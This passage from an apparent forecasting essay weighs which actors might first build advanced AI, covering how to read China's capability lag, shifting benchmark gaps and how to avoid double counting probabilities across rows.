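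A lag is also weaker evidence than it looks. It would be a mistake to read "seven months behind" as proof that China can't be first, which would shift its 9% to the other actors and raise coverage from 26% to 28%. It would also be a mistake to read a narrow gap as proof that China is about to overtake. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* shows Moonshot's Kimi K3 only four points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index in July, but by late November Moonshot was 18 points behind on a revised version of the index. Tang Jie of Z.ai also said that the real gap might be widening because American companies have many models they haven't released, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

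Double counting is harder to spot because each entry looks correct by itself. Anthropic's 20% already includes the 5% fund, so adding them to get 25% counts the fund twice. A reader who uses Metaculus' 11% for government projects in the state row should remove most of the takeover discount, because forecasters who imagine a government project are probably imagining a takeover too. Google's stake in Anthropic can also lead to double counting, since a win for Anthropic should be counted in only one row.
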